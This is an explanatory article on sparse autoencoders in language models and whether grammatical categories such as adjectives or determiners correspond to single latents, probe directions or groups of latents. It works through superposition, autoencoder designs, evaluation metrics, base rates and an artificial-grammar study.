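# Part-of-speech features in sparse autoencoders, and whether grammatical categories are discrete directions in language models

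## Sparse autoencoders and parts of speech: the background

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished language model to make that activity readable. At each word, the model's activity is a long list of numbers, none of which means much on its own. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each of the few nonzero entries stands for something a person could name. Parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective, are obvious candidates because linguists have worked out criteria for them, annotators have labelled large bodies of text with them, and it is hard to see how a model could write grammatical English without something like them.

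### One vector per token

Current language models are transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

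*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from a running vector at each position and adds its output to that vector, which the paper calls the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, the Meta model that *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) examines for grammatical categories.

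Reading any one of those 4,096 numbers on its own would be of little use. The layers access the stream only through matrix multiplication, so, ignoring some details of normalisation, an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different numbers. Directions are a better unit. A property is a direction if the model adds one fixed vector to the activation whenever a token has the property, in proportion to how strongly the token has it. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

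*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view in detail. It describes an activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each property present. It also gives a reason to expect this arrangement, which is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out, in a single step, a property stored as a direction. The paper calls this a substantive claim about networks, not a truism. There seem to be exceptions. Bondielli and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on properties that no single direction captures well.

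### More properties than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A model of English presumably has to represent far more than 4,096 things, including names, topics, idioms and constructions. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network can use those instead, which the 2022 paper calls superposition.

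The simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition" is a network that has to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A network can tolerate this if the properties rarely occur together and something filters out the weak readings. How much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones is very unclear, as the paper acknowledges.

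If real models do work this way, looking at single neurons will be misleading. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ordinary linear algebra does not help much either, because when there are more directions than dimensions, many different mixtures of directions add up to the same vector. Sparsity narrows the choice. If only a few properties are present at any token, the right mixture is likely to be one that combines only a few directions.

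Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions and, for each activation, a short list of weights on them. Computing the weights exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in all cases. A sparse autoencoder finds an approximate solution with little computation. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it is fast on very large datasets and partly because it is weak, since a stronger algorithm might recover properties from the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

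### How the autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two layers. For an activation x, the encoder computes a hidden vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, described below. The hidden vector is usually longer than x, and the ratio of their lengths is called the expansion factor. For Llama-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues used an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 32, which gives 131,072 hidden units. Each hidden unit is called a latent. Each latent has its own column in the decoder matrix, called its decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Some designs make the encoder matrix the transpose of the decoder matrix, but *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that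 letting the two differ is more common.

Researchers use the word "latent" in different ways. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) use it for the whole hidden vector in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, whereas Bondielli and colleagues use it for a single unit, which is more convenient. A latent becomes a feature once someone has proposed an explanation of when it is active and scored that explanation against data.

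Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises vectors z with too much activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term refers to grammar or to how the language model later uses the activation. If a latent for adjectives appears, it does so without anyone having specified it, and nothing in the training guarantees that it affects the model's output.

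A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a residual stream of three dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same four vectors, with all biases at zero, and let the activation be x = (3, 1.6, 1.3). Multiplying x by each direction gives 3, 2, 0.52 and −0.76. Keeping only the first two latents, the decoder produces

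$$\hat{x} = 3\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, under 2% of the squared length of x. Two numbers and the names of two latents now represent the original vector. The 0.52 on the third latent is mostly interference, because its direction partly aligns with the first latent's. Keeping it would raise the squared error to 0.85.

So the autoencoder needs some way to silence the third latent and keep the first two. There are three common ones.

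The oldest method in this literature is an L1 penalty, which sets S(z) to the sum of the latents' values and uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as σ. ReLU sets the −0.76 to zero. Training can remove the 0.52 by giving that latent a negative bias, but the latent's value will then also be too low on every token that has its property. The penalty itself also makes values too low. With λ at 0.1, lowering the first latent from 3 to 2.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but subtracts 0.005 from the penalty, so training moves the latent away from the correct value. Researchers call this shrinkage.

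Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their top-k function keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero; with k = 2 it yields exactly the reconstruction above. The drawbacks are that k is the same for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent, and that latents that are never among the k largest receive no training signal. In large autoencoders, many latents "die", meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 by initializing the encoder differently and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

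The third way is to use a threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used a function called JumpReLU, which passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise returns zero. With θ = 1, the toy example again keeps its 3 and its 2 at full strength. Each latent learns its own threshold, and the penalty is the number of active latents (the L0 norm). Because this count changes in jumps, it gives training no slope to follow, so the team had to estimate one from activations close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions were at least as faithful as those of top-k at equal sparsity.

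Menon and colleagues tried both L1 and top-k. The Llama study used a ready-made autoencoder from the research group EleutherAI, built on the design of Gao and colleagues.

A low reconstruction loss is weak evidence that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each point in the space, but it would have no structure worth studying. Actual reconstructions are also imperfect. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest autoencoder, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Separate scores are needed to test whether a particular latent represents a particular category.

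### What a part of speech is

Linguists classify words by which endings they take and which positions they can fill. School grammar instead goes by meaning, defining a noun as a word that names a person, place or thing. In *Universal Dependencies*, de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) compare "the army completely destroyed the city" with "the army's complete destruction of the city". Both describe the same event, but "destruction" is a noun because it has the form and distribution of one, so it goes with the adjective "complete", while the verb goes with the adverb "completely". The criteria differ between languages. Czech adjectives inflect for gender, number, case and degree. English adjectives inflect at most for degree ("small, smaller"), and many don't inflect at all, so linguists identify them mainly by their position, which is typically right before the noun they describe.

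Parts of speech are defined largely by neighbouring words, so plain text contains much of the evidence needed to identify them. Levshina (2023), in *Word Classes in Corpus Linguistics*, reviews attempts to derive the classes from text alone. In one 1998 study, Redington, Chater and Finch clustered words from transcripts of speech to children by the words to their left and right, and obtained recognisable groups of adjectives, common nouns, prepositions and verbs. A system that learns to predict the next word is trained on far more of the same kind of evidence.

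Universal Dependencies, which de Marneffe and colleagues describe, is both a common annotation scheme for many languages and a collection of annotated corpora, called treebanks. By late 2020, the collection had 183 treebanks covering 104 languages. Every word gets one of 17 part-of-speech tags. Six tags belong to open classes, which readily admit new words, and eight to closed classes, which are small and fairly fixed.

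| Class | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open | NOUN, PROPN (proper noun), VERB, ADJ, ADV, INTJ (interjection) |
| Closed | DET (determiner), PRON (pronoun), ADP (preposition or postposition), AUX (auxiliary), CCONJ and SCONJ (coordinating and subordinating conjunction), NUM (numeral), PART (particle) |
| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM (symbol), X (anything else, such as foreign words) |

The distinction matters a good deal when searching among latents. A few latents, each tied to one word form, could cover most determiners without representing a general notion of "determiner", but a few such latents could not cover most nouns.

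A word's part-of-speech tag depends partly on context. "Drink" is a verb in "to drink" and a noun in "the drink". In "the sick", the word "sick" fills the place of a noun, but the tagging scheme is meant to record a word's regular behaviour, not an exceptional use in one sentence. A tag that simply followed from the word's role in the sentence would add no information. Some words don't fit neatly into one category, such as Levshina's example "worth", which is part adjective and part preposition. Automatic taggers now agree with the reference labels on more than 97% of tokens, about as well as human annotators agree with one another, so a latent that matched the tags perfectly would be slightly suspicious.

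### From words to tokens, and from tokens to probes

Because treebanks label words while language models process tokens, Bondielli and colleagues matched the two by character position. For each word in the treebank, they found all the tokens that overlap it, kept the leftmost, and used the latents active there to represent the word. They reasoned that the word's identity first becomes available to the model at that token, and that averaging over all the tokens might dilute whatever marks the category.

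The drawback of this choice is that a transformer of this kind computes each activation from only the current and earlier tokens. If a tokeniser splits "weakness" into "weak" and "ness", the activation at "weak" cannot reflect the ending. The same problem arises with undivided words. The grammatical role of "light" in "the light" depends on whether the next word is "was", "bulbs" or "blue". Any such study will therefore include some errors that no reader could avoid without seeing the later text.

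With a label attached to each vector, the usual next step is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the label. For adjectives it learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and estimates

$$p(\mathrm{ADJ} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

where v may be the raw activation x or the latent vector z. Bondielli and colleagues trained one such probe per tag on the latents, with an L1 penalty on the weights that drives most of them to exactly zero. Those that stay positive pick out the latents that speak for the category.

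A successful probe shows that a part of speech can be recovered from the activations, but not how it is represented. A single latent might be active on all adjectives and nothing else, or several hundred might each cover a few adjectives while the probe adds them up. The probe could be equally accurate in both cases, and its accuracy would not establish that the language model uses the information.

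### From sparse word vectors to the present question

Sparse dictionaries are older than language models. Cunningham and colleagues trace the problem to Olshausen and Field, who studied sparse codes for natural images in the 1990s. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues converted dense word vectors into longer ones made up mostly of zeros and found the new dimensions easier to interpret. Each word form had a single vector, so "drink" had the same entry as a noun and as a verb. In 2021, Yun and colleagues used vectors in context, learning one sparse dictionary for all layers of a transformer's residual stream. Work on superposition then gave researchers a reason to expect such dictionaries to succeed, and in 2023 two groups reported sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features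 in Language Models*, trained theirs mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into as many as 131,072 latents. They took no position on whether models are really composed of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact.

Parts of speech offer a way to test that doubt, because the categories exist independently of how anyone interprets the latents. Results so far conflict. Menon and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial fragment of English and reported features for every part of speech in it, including one active only on adjectives. Bondielli and colleagues found the 17 tags highly recoverable in Llama-3-8B, but spread over groups of latents, with no one-to-one match between latent and category. It remains unclear whether a language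 model represents adjectives as one direction or as a collection of narrower ones, or whether "adjective" is only a label that a probe can piece together from the model's activations.

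## What would count as a direction for a part of speech

The claim that a language model has a direction for adjectives can mean at least five things. These meanings require different evidence, and most do not follow from one another.

| Claim | What has to be true of adjectives |
|---|---|
| Recoverability | A linear probe can tell from the activations which words are adjectives |
| One-to-one match | A single latent is active on nearly all adjectives and on almost nothing else |
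| Coverage | There is a group of latents of which at least one is active on nearly every adjective |
| Clustering | The activations of adjectives lie close together, or vary within a small subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) |
| Use | Changing the relevant part of the activation changes the model's output in the way the category predicts |

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate claims about how a representation forms from claims about whether the model uses it. On their definition, a model represents a category linearly at a given layer if

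$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here emb(x) is the activation at that layer, y(x) is the correct label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and ε is the largest acceptable average penalty over the data D. If each error has a penalty of 1, the condition is that some linear probe reaches an accuracy of 1 − ε. A claim that leaves out the model, the layer, the category or the data is nearly impossible to falsify, because its defender can answer any failure by switching to another layer or redefining the category. Claims about latents should also specify the autoencoder.

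A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the categories are drawn. The survey describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for telling the current player's stones from the opponent's were 99% accurate. The model had encoded the stones relative to whose turn it was. Similarly, a language model might group words by whether they modify a noun, which would put "stone" in "stone wall" together with "grey" in "grey wall". A probe for the official tag ADJ would then do moderately well, and its errors would partly reflect the tagging scheme.

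### Which claims imply which

A one-to-one latent implies recoverability, because its encoder weights and bias already form a linear probe. With top-k, this is only approximately true, because whether the latent is active also depends on how strongly other latents respond. A one-to-one latent also satisfies coverage, as a group of one latent.

A probe can recover a part of speech even if no single latent matches it, since the probe can add up many latents that each cover, for example, a few adjectives. A probe could also succeed without the language model processing the word's context. When Bondielli and colleagues trained their probe on Llama's layer-0 embeddings, which contain no information about context, it reached 88% accuracy, the same as their probe on the latents of layer 30. Much of what a successful probe detects may therefore be the identity of the word.

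Coverage is weaker still. For a category c, Bondielli and colleagues define the coverage of a group L as the share of the category's tokens T on which at least one latent in the group is active:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(L) = \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, \ell \in L : a_\ell(t) > 0\big]$$

The formula counts only tokens of the category, so activity on other tokens doesn't lower coverage. A latent that is active on every token in the corpus completely covers adjectives, nouns and commas without distinguishing between them. High coverage therefore doesn't imply recoverability. When the team tested its groups on short constructed sentences, the groups detected 94% of the relevant words on average, but only 19% of their signals were correct.

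Conversely, a probe could recover a part of speech that no latent covers, though this counterexample is more contrived. If every part of speech except adjectives had its own latents, a probe could recognise an adjective because none of those latents was active.

Clustering depends on the distances between words, which a shared direction may hardly affect. Suppose all adjectives have a component of size 3 along one direction, nouns have none, and the rest of each word's activation has length 30 and is at right angles to the rest of every other word's. Two adjectives are then 42.4 apart, while an adjective and a noun are 42.5 apart. A plot of nearest neighbours would not show a cluster, but a latent that reads that one direction could identify adjectives without error. Conversely, a category can occupy a small subspace without having a latent of its own. Lee and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues'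 finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and no single direction separates each day from the rest.

None of the four claims about formation implies that the model uses the direction. The clearest counterexample for grammar comes from Menon and colleagues, who found a latent that tracked adjectives closely but saw essentially no change in the generated text when they clamped it. Use also doesn't imply that a single latent matches the category, because a neuron in the next layer can add up a hundred narrow directions as easily as it can read one broad one. A model could therefore treat adjectives as a class in everything it writes without an autoencoder learning a single latent for them.

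### Reading a direction and writing one

"Direction" can mean a latent's encoder weights, its decoder weights or the weights of a probe. In Llama-3-8B, each of these is a list of 4,096 numbers, and researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why a vector added to an activation and the weights of a probe are different kinds of object. If all activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, an added vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but the probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ for the probe to give the same answers as before. The two rules coincide when $A$ is a rotation, but not in general, so saying that a probe's weights are the direction the model adds requires a further assumption about the geometry of the space.

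A probe's weights can detect one category perfectly and still change another when added to an activation. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) for adjectives and (0.6, 0.8) for plurals. The plural vector has a component along the adjective vector, so a probe for adjectives has to subtract the influence of plurals. The weights (1, −0.75) do this, giving 1 for an adjective and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a plural. If a researcher adds these weights to an activation to make it "more adjectival", this is the same as adding about 1.56 times the adjective vector and subtracting about 0.94 times the plural vector, so the activation also becomes less plural.

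For this reason, a good probe for adjectives does not by itself give a vector that makes a model treat a word as an adjective. Most of the evidence on parts of speech is about reading them from a model's activations.

### Ways of finding a latent

The oldest method is to look at the text on which a latent is most active. Menon and colleagues began this way. They examined each latent by hand and formed a hypothesis from positive and negative examples before scoring it. They did this only for autoencoders whose reconstructions still let the model write valid sentences. Reading examples is a good way to get ideas, but the strongest examples are a biased sample. A latent's twenty highest activations might all be on adjectives while most of its weaker ones fall on nouns. The reader also can't tell from these examples how many adjectives the latent misses.

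Nobody can read through a hundred thousand latents, so researchers give each latent's top examples to a language model and ask it for a description. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents, publishes many such labels. Menon and colleagues decided against this method because a language model might not know their artificial grammars. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) raises the more general objection that such a label summarises the text around a latent's activity but doesn't show how the model's computation changes when someone switches the latent off.

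Testing labels improves them. EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that predicts where the latent is active, and requires high recall and high precision. For a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", its example, the label "the word stop" would be too broad and "stop after don't" too narrow. The label "adjectives" would also be too broad for a latent that is active on colour words, but a reader who saw only the top examples might well accept it.

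Every word already has a part-of-speech label, so researchers can skip the description and compare the latent with the tag. Menon and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if a latent has the same positive value on all adjectives and is zero everywhere else. This score depends both on whether the latent is active on the right words and on whether it is equally active on all of them. For example, a latent might be active on every adjective and nothing else, but vary in strength with a standard deviation of half its mean on those words. If adjectives make up 6.5% of the text, its correlation with the tag is 0.89, even though it detects adjectives without error.

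The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used AUC to measure how well a token's part-of-speech tag predicts whether a dense latent of Gemma 2 2B is active. They used about 200,000 tagged tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. Single categories such as verbs predicted this poorly. When the team merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", many latents in early layers reached an AUC of about 0.8.

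Sparse probes like those of Bondielli and colleagues instead weigh all latents at once and rank them. This can find latents that are informative only in combination, but each latent's weight depends on which others are available. If two latents carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, so a latent's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the category. Bondielli and colleagues also warn against treating the weights as causal evidence.

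A last method compares sentences that differ as little as possible. Bondielli and colleagues built simple sentences such as "There is a dog" and then inserted an adjective such as "loyal". More latents from the adjective group became active. But inserting an adjective also adds a particular word, changes which words are adjacent and lengthens the sentence, any of which could explain the extra activity. The team also found that a set of latents that appeared to respond to the pronoun "I" actually responded to the first token of the text. When they put "1." in front of the sentence, the activity moved from "I" to "1". Pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink" are better in that they keep the word the same while changing its category, but a latent that responds to any word after "the" would still pass the test.

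### The base rate of adjectives

How demanding a match is depends on how common the category is. Bondielli and colleagues used the English treebank GUM, and by their count its training portion has 177,410 tokens, of which 11,489 (6.5%) are adjectives.

Suppose that a latent is active on 90% of adjectives and on only 5% of everything else. It would look convincing on a handful of examples. Across the treebank it is active on about 10,340 adjectives. There are 165,921 other tokens, and 5% of them is about 8,296. The latent's precision is therefore

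$$\frac{10{,}340}{10{,}340 + 8{,}296} \approx 55.5\%$$

Almost half of the words that activate this "adjective latent" are not adjectives. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, it would have to activate on at most 0.7% of non-adjectives.

The various scores give very different impressions of this one latent.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% |
| AUC, with the latent predicting the tag | 0.93 |
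| Recall | 90% |
| AUC, with the tag predicting the latent | 0.77 |
| F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.69 |
| Correlation with the tag, counting the latent as on or off | 0.68 |
| Precision | 55.5% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, since a latent that is never active would score 93.5%. The two AUC values differ because the first averages recall with the share of other words on which the latent is inactive, and neither of those rates depends on how rare adjectives are. Sun and colleagues used the second version, which starts from the latent's activity, so false alarms lower the score when the category is rare. Their scores would be lower than those of a study that predicted in the other direction, even if the latents were equally good.

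The same hit and false-alarm rates give higher precision for common tags than for rare ones. In GUM, they would give a precision of 78% for nouns, which are 16.5% of the tokens, and 23% for subordinating conjunctions, which are 1.6%. In an artificial language with only six parts of speech, most of them are much more common than the rarer tags in English, so a latent with the same error rates will tend to have higher precision there.

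Base rates also limit what some studies could have found. Sun and colleagues looked only at dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. At the proportions in GUM, a latent that dense could have a precision of at most 65% for adjectives, even if it were active on every adjective. Their poor results for single tags provide evidence about nouns, which are common enough to have a dense latent, but very little about adjectives, because a latent that matched adjectives one-to-one would be too sparse to be in the sample.

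### Latents for the current word and for the next

A latent that is active on "loyal" in "a loyal dog" might represent that the word is an adjective or that a noun is expected next, and its activity on that word alone doesn't show which.

In the artificial English of Menon and colleagues, only a noun can follow an adjective, and an adjective is the only word after which a noun is certain. A latent for "this is an adjective" and a latent for "the next word must be a noun" would therefore be active on exactly the same tokens and get the same score on every measure in the table above. In natural English, the two would differ. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, determiners in GUM nearly always come before the word they belong to, which is a noun in 88% of cases and on average 1.6 words away. A latent for an upcoming noun should therefore often be active on "the" and "a",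 while an adjective latent should not. On the last word of "the dog is loyal", only the adjective latent should be active. A researcher who tests only adjectives placed before nouns cannot tell which of the two latents they have found.

Automated labels are often unclear about which word a latent is active on. Neuronpedia gives two labels for latent 75257 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, produced by different language models. One is "specific modified nouns", and the other describes adjectives immediately before a noun. In "loyal dog", the first label implies that the latent is active on "dog", and the second implies that it is active on "loyal". At least one label must be wrong, though both labeling models presumably saw similar phrases.

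The latent's weights offer a way to check. Liu and Deng compare its encoder weights with the vectors the model uses for input tokens to score how strongly each token would activate the latent. They then compare its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to produce output, which shows which tokens the latent promotes, or makes more likely to come next. On Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any latents in the first layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but over half did at the last layer. Coherent sets of input tokens became rarer with depth and had almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Sun and colleagues found a clear case near the end of Gemma 2 2B, where 114 latents each promoted or suppressed tokens that almost all began with the same letter. These latents concerned the first letter of the next token, regardless of the current one.

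Layer 30 of Llama is close to the output, so some of the latents that Bondielli and colleagues assign to adjectives may instead help predict the word that follows an adjective. They found broadly similar results at layers 2 and 15, so prediction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But matching each latent with the current word's tag cannot distinguish latents that represent the current word from latents that predict the next one.

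If the model uses a latent that is active on adjectives, that latent should mostly promote nouns, as Menon and colleagues point out for their grammar. A latent that promotes adjectives is more likely to be active on words such as "very".

### "The" and the determiners

An autoencoder can be expected to learn a latent for the word "the", which is easy to mistake for a determiner latent. Neuronpedia lists one candidate in the first set of latents for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. One of its automated labels is "occurrences of the word 'the'", and another describes sentences in which a noun follows "the". Nearly every "the" is a determiner, so a latent that fires only on "the" would have almost perfect precision as a determiner latent.

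Recall would distinguish a latent that is active only on "the" from a determiner latent. The whole of GUM contains 17,332 determiners under the Universal Dependencies scheme. Subtracting "a" and "an" (4,361), "this" (976), "all" (485), "that" (338) and several less frequent words leaves at most about 60% for "the". A determiner latent would also have to be active on the other 40%.

As a group, however, latents for single words would do very well, as expected for a closed class. Five of them, for "the", "a", "this", "all" and "that", could cover up to 95% of determiners, the threshold Bondielli and colleagues use for the size of a group. The latent for "that" would be a poor member of the group, because only 13% of uses of "that" in GUM are determiners. The rest are mostly pronouns and conjunctions. A latent that is active on "that" in "that dog" but not in "I know that dogs bark" would be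 better evidence for a general notion of determiners. Even this test is imperfect, since the model has not yet seen the next word when it processes "that".

### A latent for adjectives, or for the word "adjective"

Neuronpedia has two automated labels for latent 3451 at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. One is "grammatical elements, specifically nouns, adjectives, pronouns, and verbs", so someone searching the site for a part-of-speech latent could reasonably conclude that they had found one.

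The numbers on the same page make that reading very unlikely. The latent is active on 0.015% of tokens, about one in 6,700. If adjectives are roughly as common in GPT-2's text as in GUM, it could be active on at most 0.23% of adjectives, even if it were active on nothing else. A latent active on all nouns, adjectives, pronouns and verbs would be active on more than 40% of tokens.

The tokens the latent promotes suggest a better explanation, which is that it tracks talk about grammar. They include " noun", " adjective", " pronouns", " suffix" and " verbs", along with the fragment "matical", which completes "grammatical". An ordinary adjective like "loyal" doesn't make the word "adjective" more likely to come next, but a sentence in a textbook or a dictionary entry does. This evidence is indirect, and promoted tokens are only a rough guide when most of the model's layers are still to come.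 Checking the passages on which the latent is active would settle the question.

Neuronpedia labels another latent, number 4787 at layer 2 of the same model, "nouns and adjectives". The label is similar to the one for 3451, and from the label alone 4787 could be either kind of latent. Its density would be the first thing to check, because nouns and adjectives make up 23% of the tokens in GUM, and a latent that matched them would have to be active on about that share of all text.

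## The adjective latent in a model trained on an artificial grammar

The claim that a sparse autoencoder can have a latent for adjectives comes from a study by Menon and colleagues, posted in October 2024 and published in April 2025. They used artificial languages because the experimenter writes the rules and so knows which category produced each word. In natural English, a latent may disagree with a part-of-speech tag because the tagging scheme is wrong, but an artificial grammar rules out that explanation.

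Their three languages are nested brackets, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English. Latents for the arithmetic language suggested that the model represented types of symbol, so the English fragment was an obvious place to look for parts of speech.

### Sixty words and a few rules

The English fragment has rules for sentences (S), noun phrases (NP) and verb phrases (VP):

$$\begin{aligned} S &\to NP\ VP \\ NP &\to Pro \mid N \mid NP\ Conj\ NP \mid Adj\ N \\ VP &\to V \mid V\ NP \mid VP\ Conj\ VP \mid VP\ Adv \end{aligned}$$

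To generate a sentence, a program starts with S and replaces each symbol with one of the options to the right of its arrow, picking at random with fixed probabilities, until only words remain. One possible pattern is Adj N V N Adv, as in the English sentence "loyal dogs chase cats quietly". Each of the six parts of speech has ten words.

The grammar omits much of English, including determiners, inflections, relative clauses and subject-verb agreement. An adjective can appear only directly before a noun, so neither "dogs are loyal" nor "old loyal dogs" is possible. What can come next depends on the current word as follows.

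| Current word | Possible next token |
|---|---|
| Adjective | Noun |
| Verb | Anything except another verb |
| Adverb | Adverb, conjunction or end of text |
| Noun or pronoun in the subject | Verb or conjunction |
| Noun or pronoun in the object | Adverb, conjunction or end of text |
| Conjunction between noun phrases | Noun, pronoun or adjective |
| Conjunction between verb phrases | Verb |

If the current word is an adjective, verb or adverb, its category is enough to determine what kind of word comes next. For nouns, pronouns and conjunctions, the model also needs information from earlier in the sentence, and sometimes even that is not enough. For example, "Dogs chase cats and" could continue with the noun "birds" or the verb "sleep".

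The generator also picks each word by its category alone, so whether an adjective is "loyal" or "old" makes no difference to the rest of the sentence. A model could keep only the word's category and predict the next token just as well. This makes the fragment close to a best case for finding a single latent per category.

The language model is a transformer with 128-dimensional vectors and two blocks, each consisting of attention followed by an MLP. Menon and colleagues trained it for 70,000 steps on freshly generated sentences, after which more than 99% of the sentences it wrote were grammatical. They attached their autoencoders to the residual stream between the two blocks. At that point the model has used attention once and has one block left to act on whatever the latents represent.

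### The four correlations

The team trained autoencoders with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 latents for 5,000 steps each and searched the latents by hand. The autoencoders trained with top-k contained latents that closely matched parts of speech.

| Part of speech | Correlation of the best latent with the category |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.999 |
| Adjectives | 0.985 |
| Verbs | 0.964 |
| Conjunctions | 0.932 |

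According to the main text of the study, there is a latent for every part of speech in the grammar, but the list of correlations has only these four and omits nouns and pronouns. One possible reason is that the tokens that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, so the difference between the two roles is more useful to the model than what they share. The autoencoder might then have learned separate latents for subject nouns and object nouns, though the correlations can't confirm this guess.

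The adjective latent was active only on adjectives, wherever they appeared in the sentence, though its activation varied in strength. It is therefore a one-to-one latent, or very close to it. Bondielli and colleagues found no latent that close to one-to-one for any tag in Llama-3-8B.

The figure for conjunctions is harder to interpret. If a tenth of the tokens are conjunctions, a correlation of 0.932 would fit a latent that is active on exactly the conjunctions, with a strength whose standard deviation is 37% of its mean. It would also fit a latent of constant strength that covers every conjunction but has a precision of only 88%. Only precision and recall would distinguish the first latent, a perfect detector, from the second, a mediocre one.

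### As many active latents as dimensions

All four latents come from autoencoders with 1,024 latents and k = 128. Each could keep 128 latents active at every token to reconstruct an activation with only 128 dimensions.

Allowing 128 active latents for a 128-dimensional activation is hardly sparse. An autoencoder with 256 latents, one for the positive half and one for the negative half of each axis, could reconstruct every activation exactly with at most 128 active at once, and its latents would be no more interpretable than the raw numbers. Menon and colleagues' autoencoder had 1,024 latents, so nothing in the training loss rewarded it for finding categories. If it used all 128 places, its average latent was active on one token in eight, often enough to count as dense.

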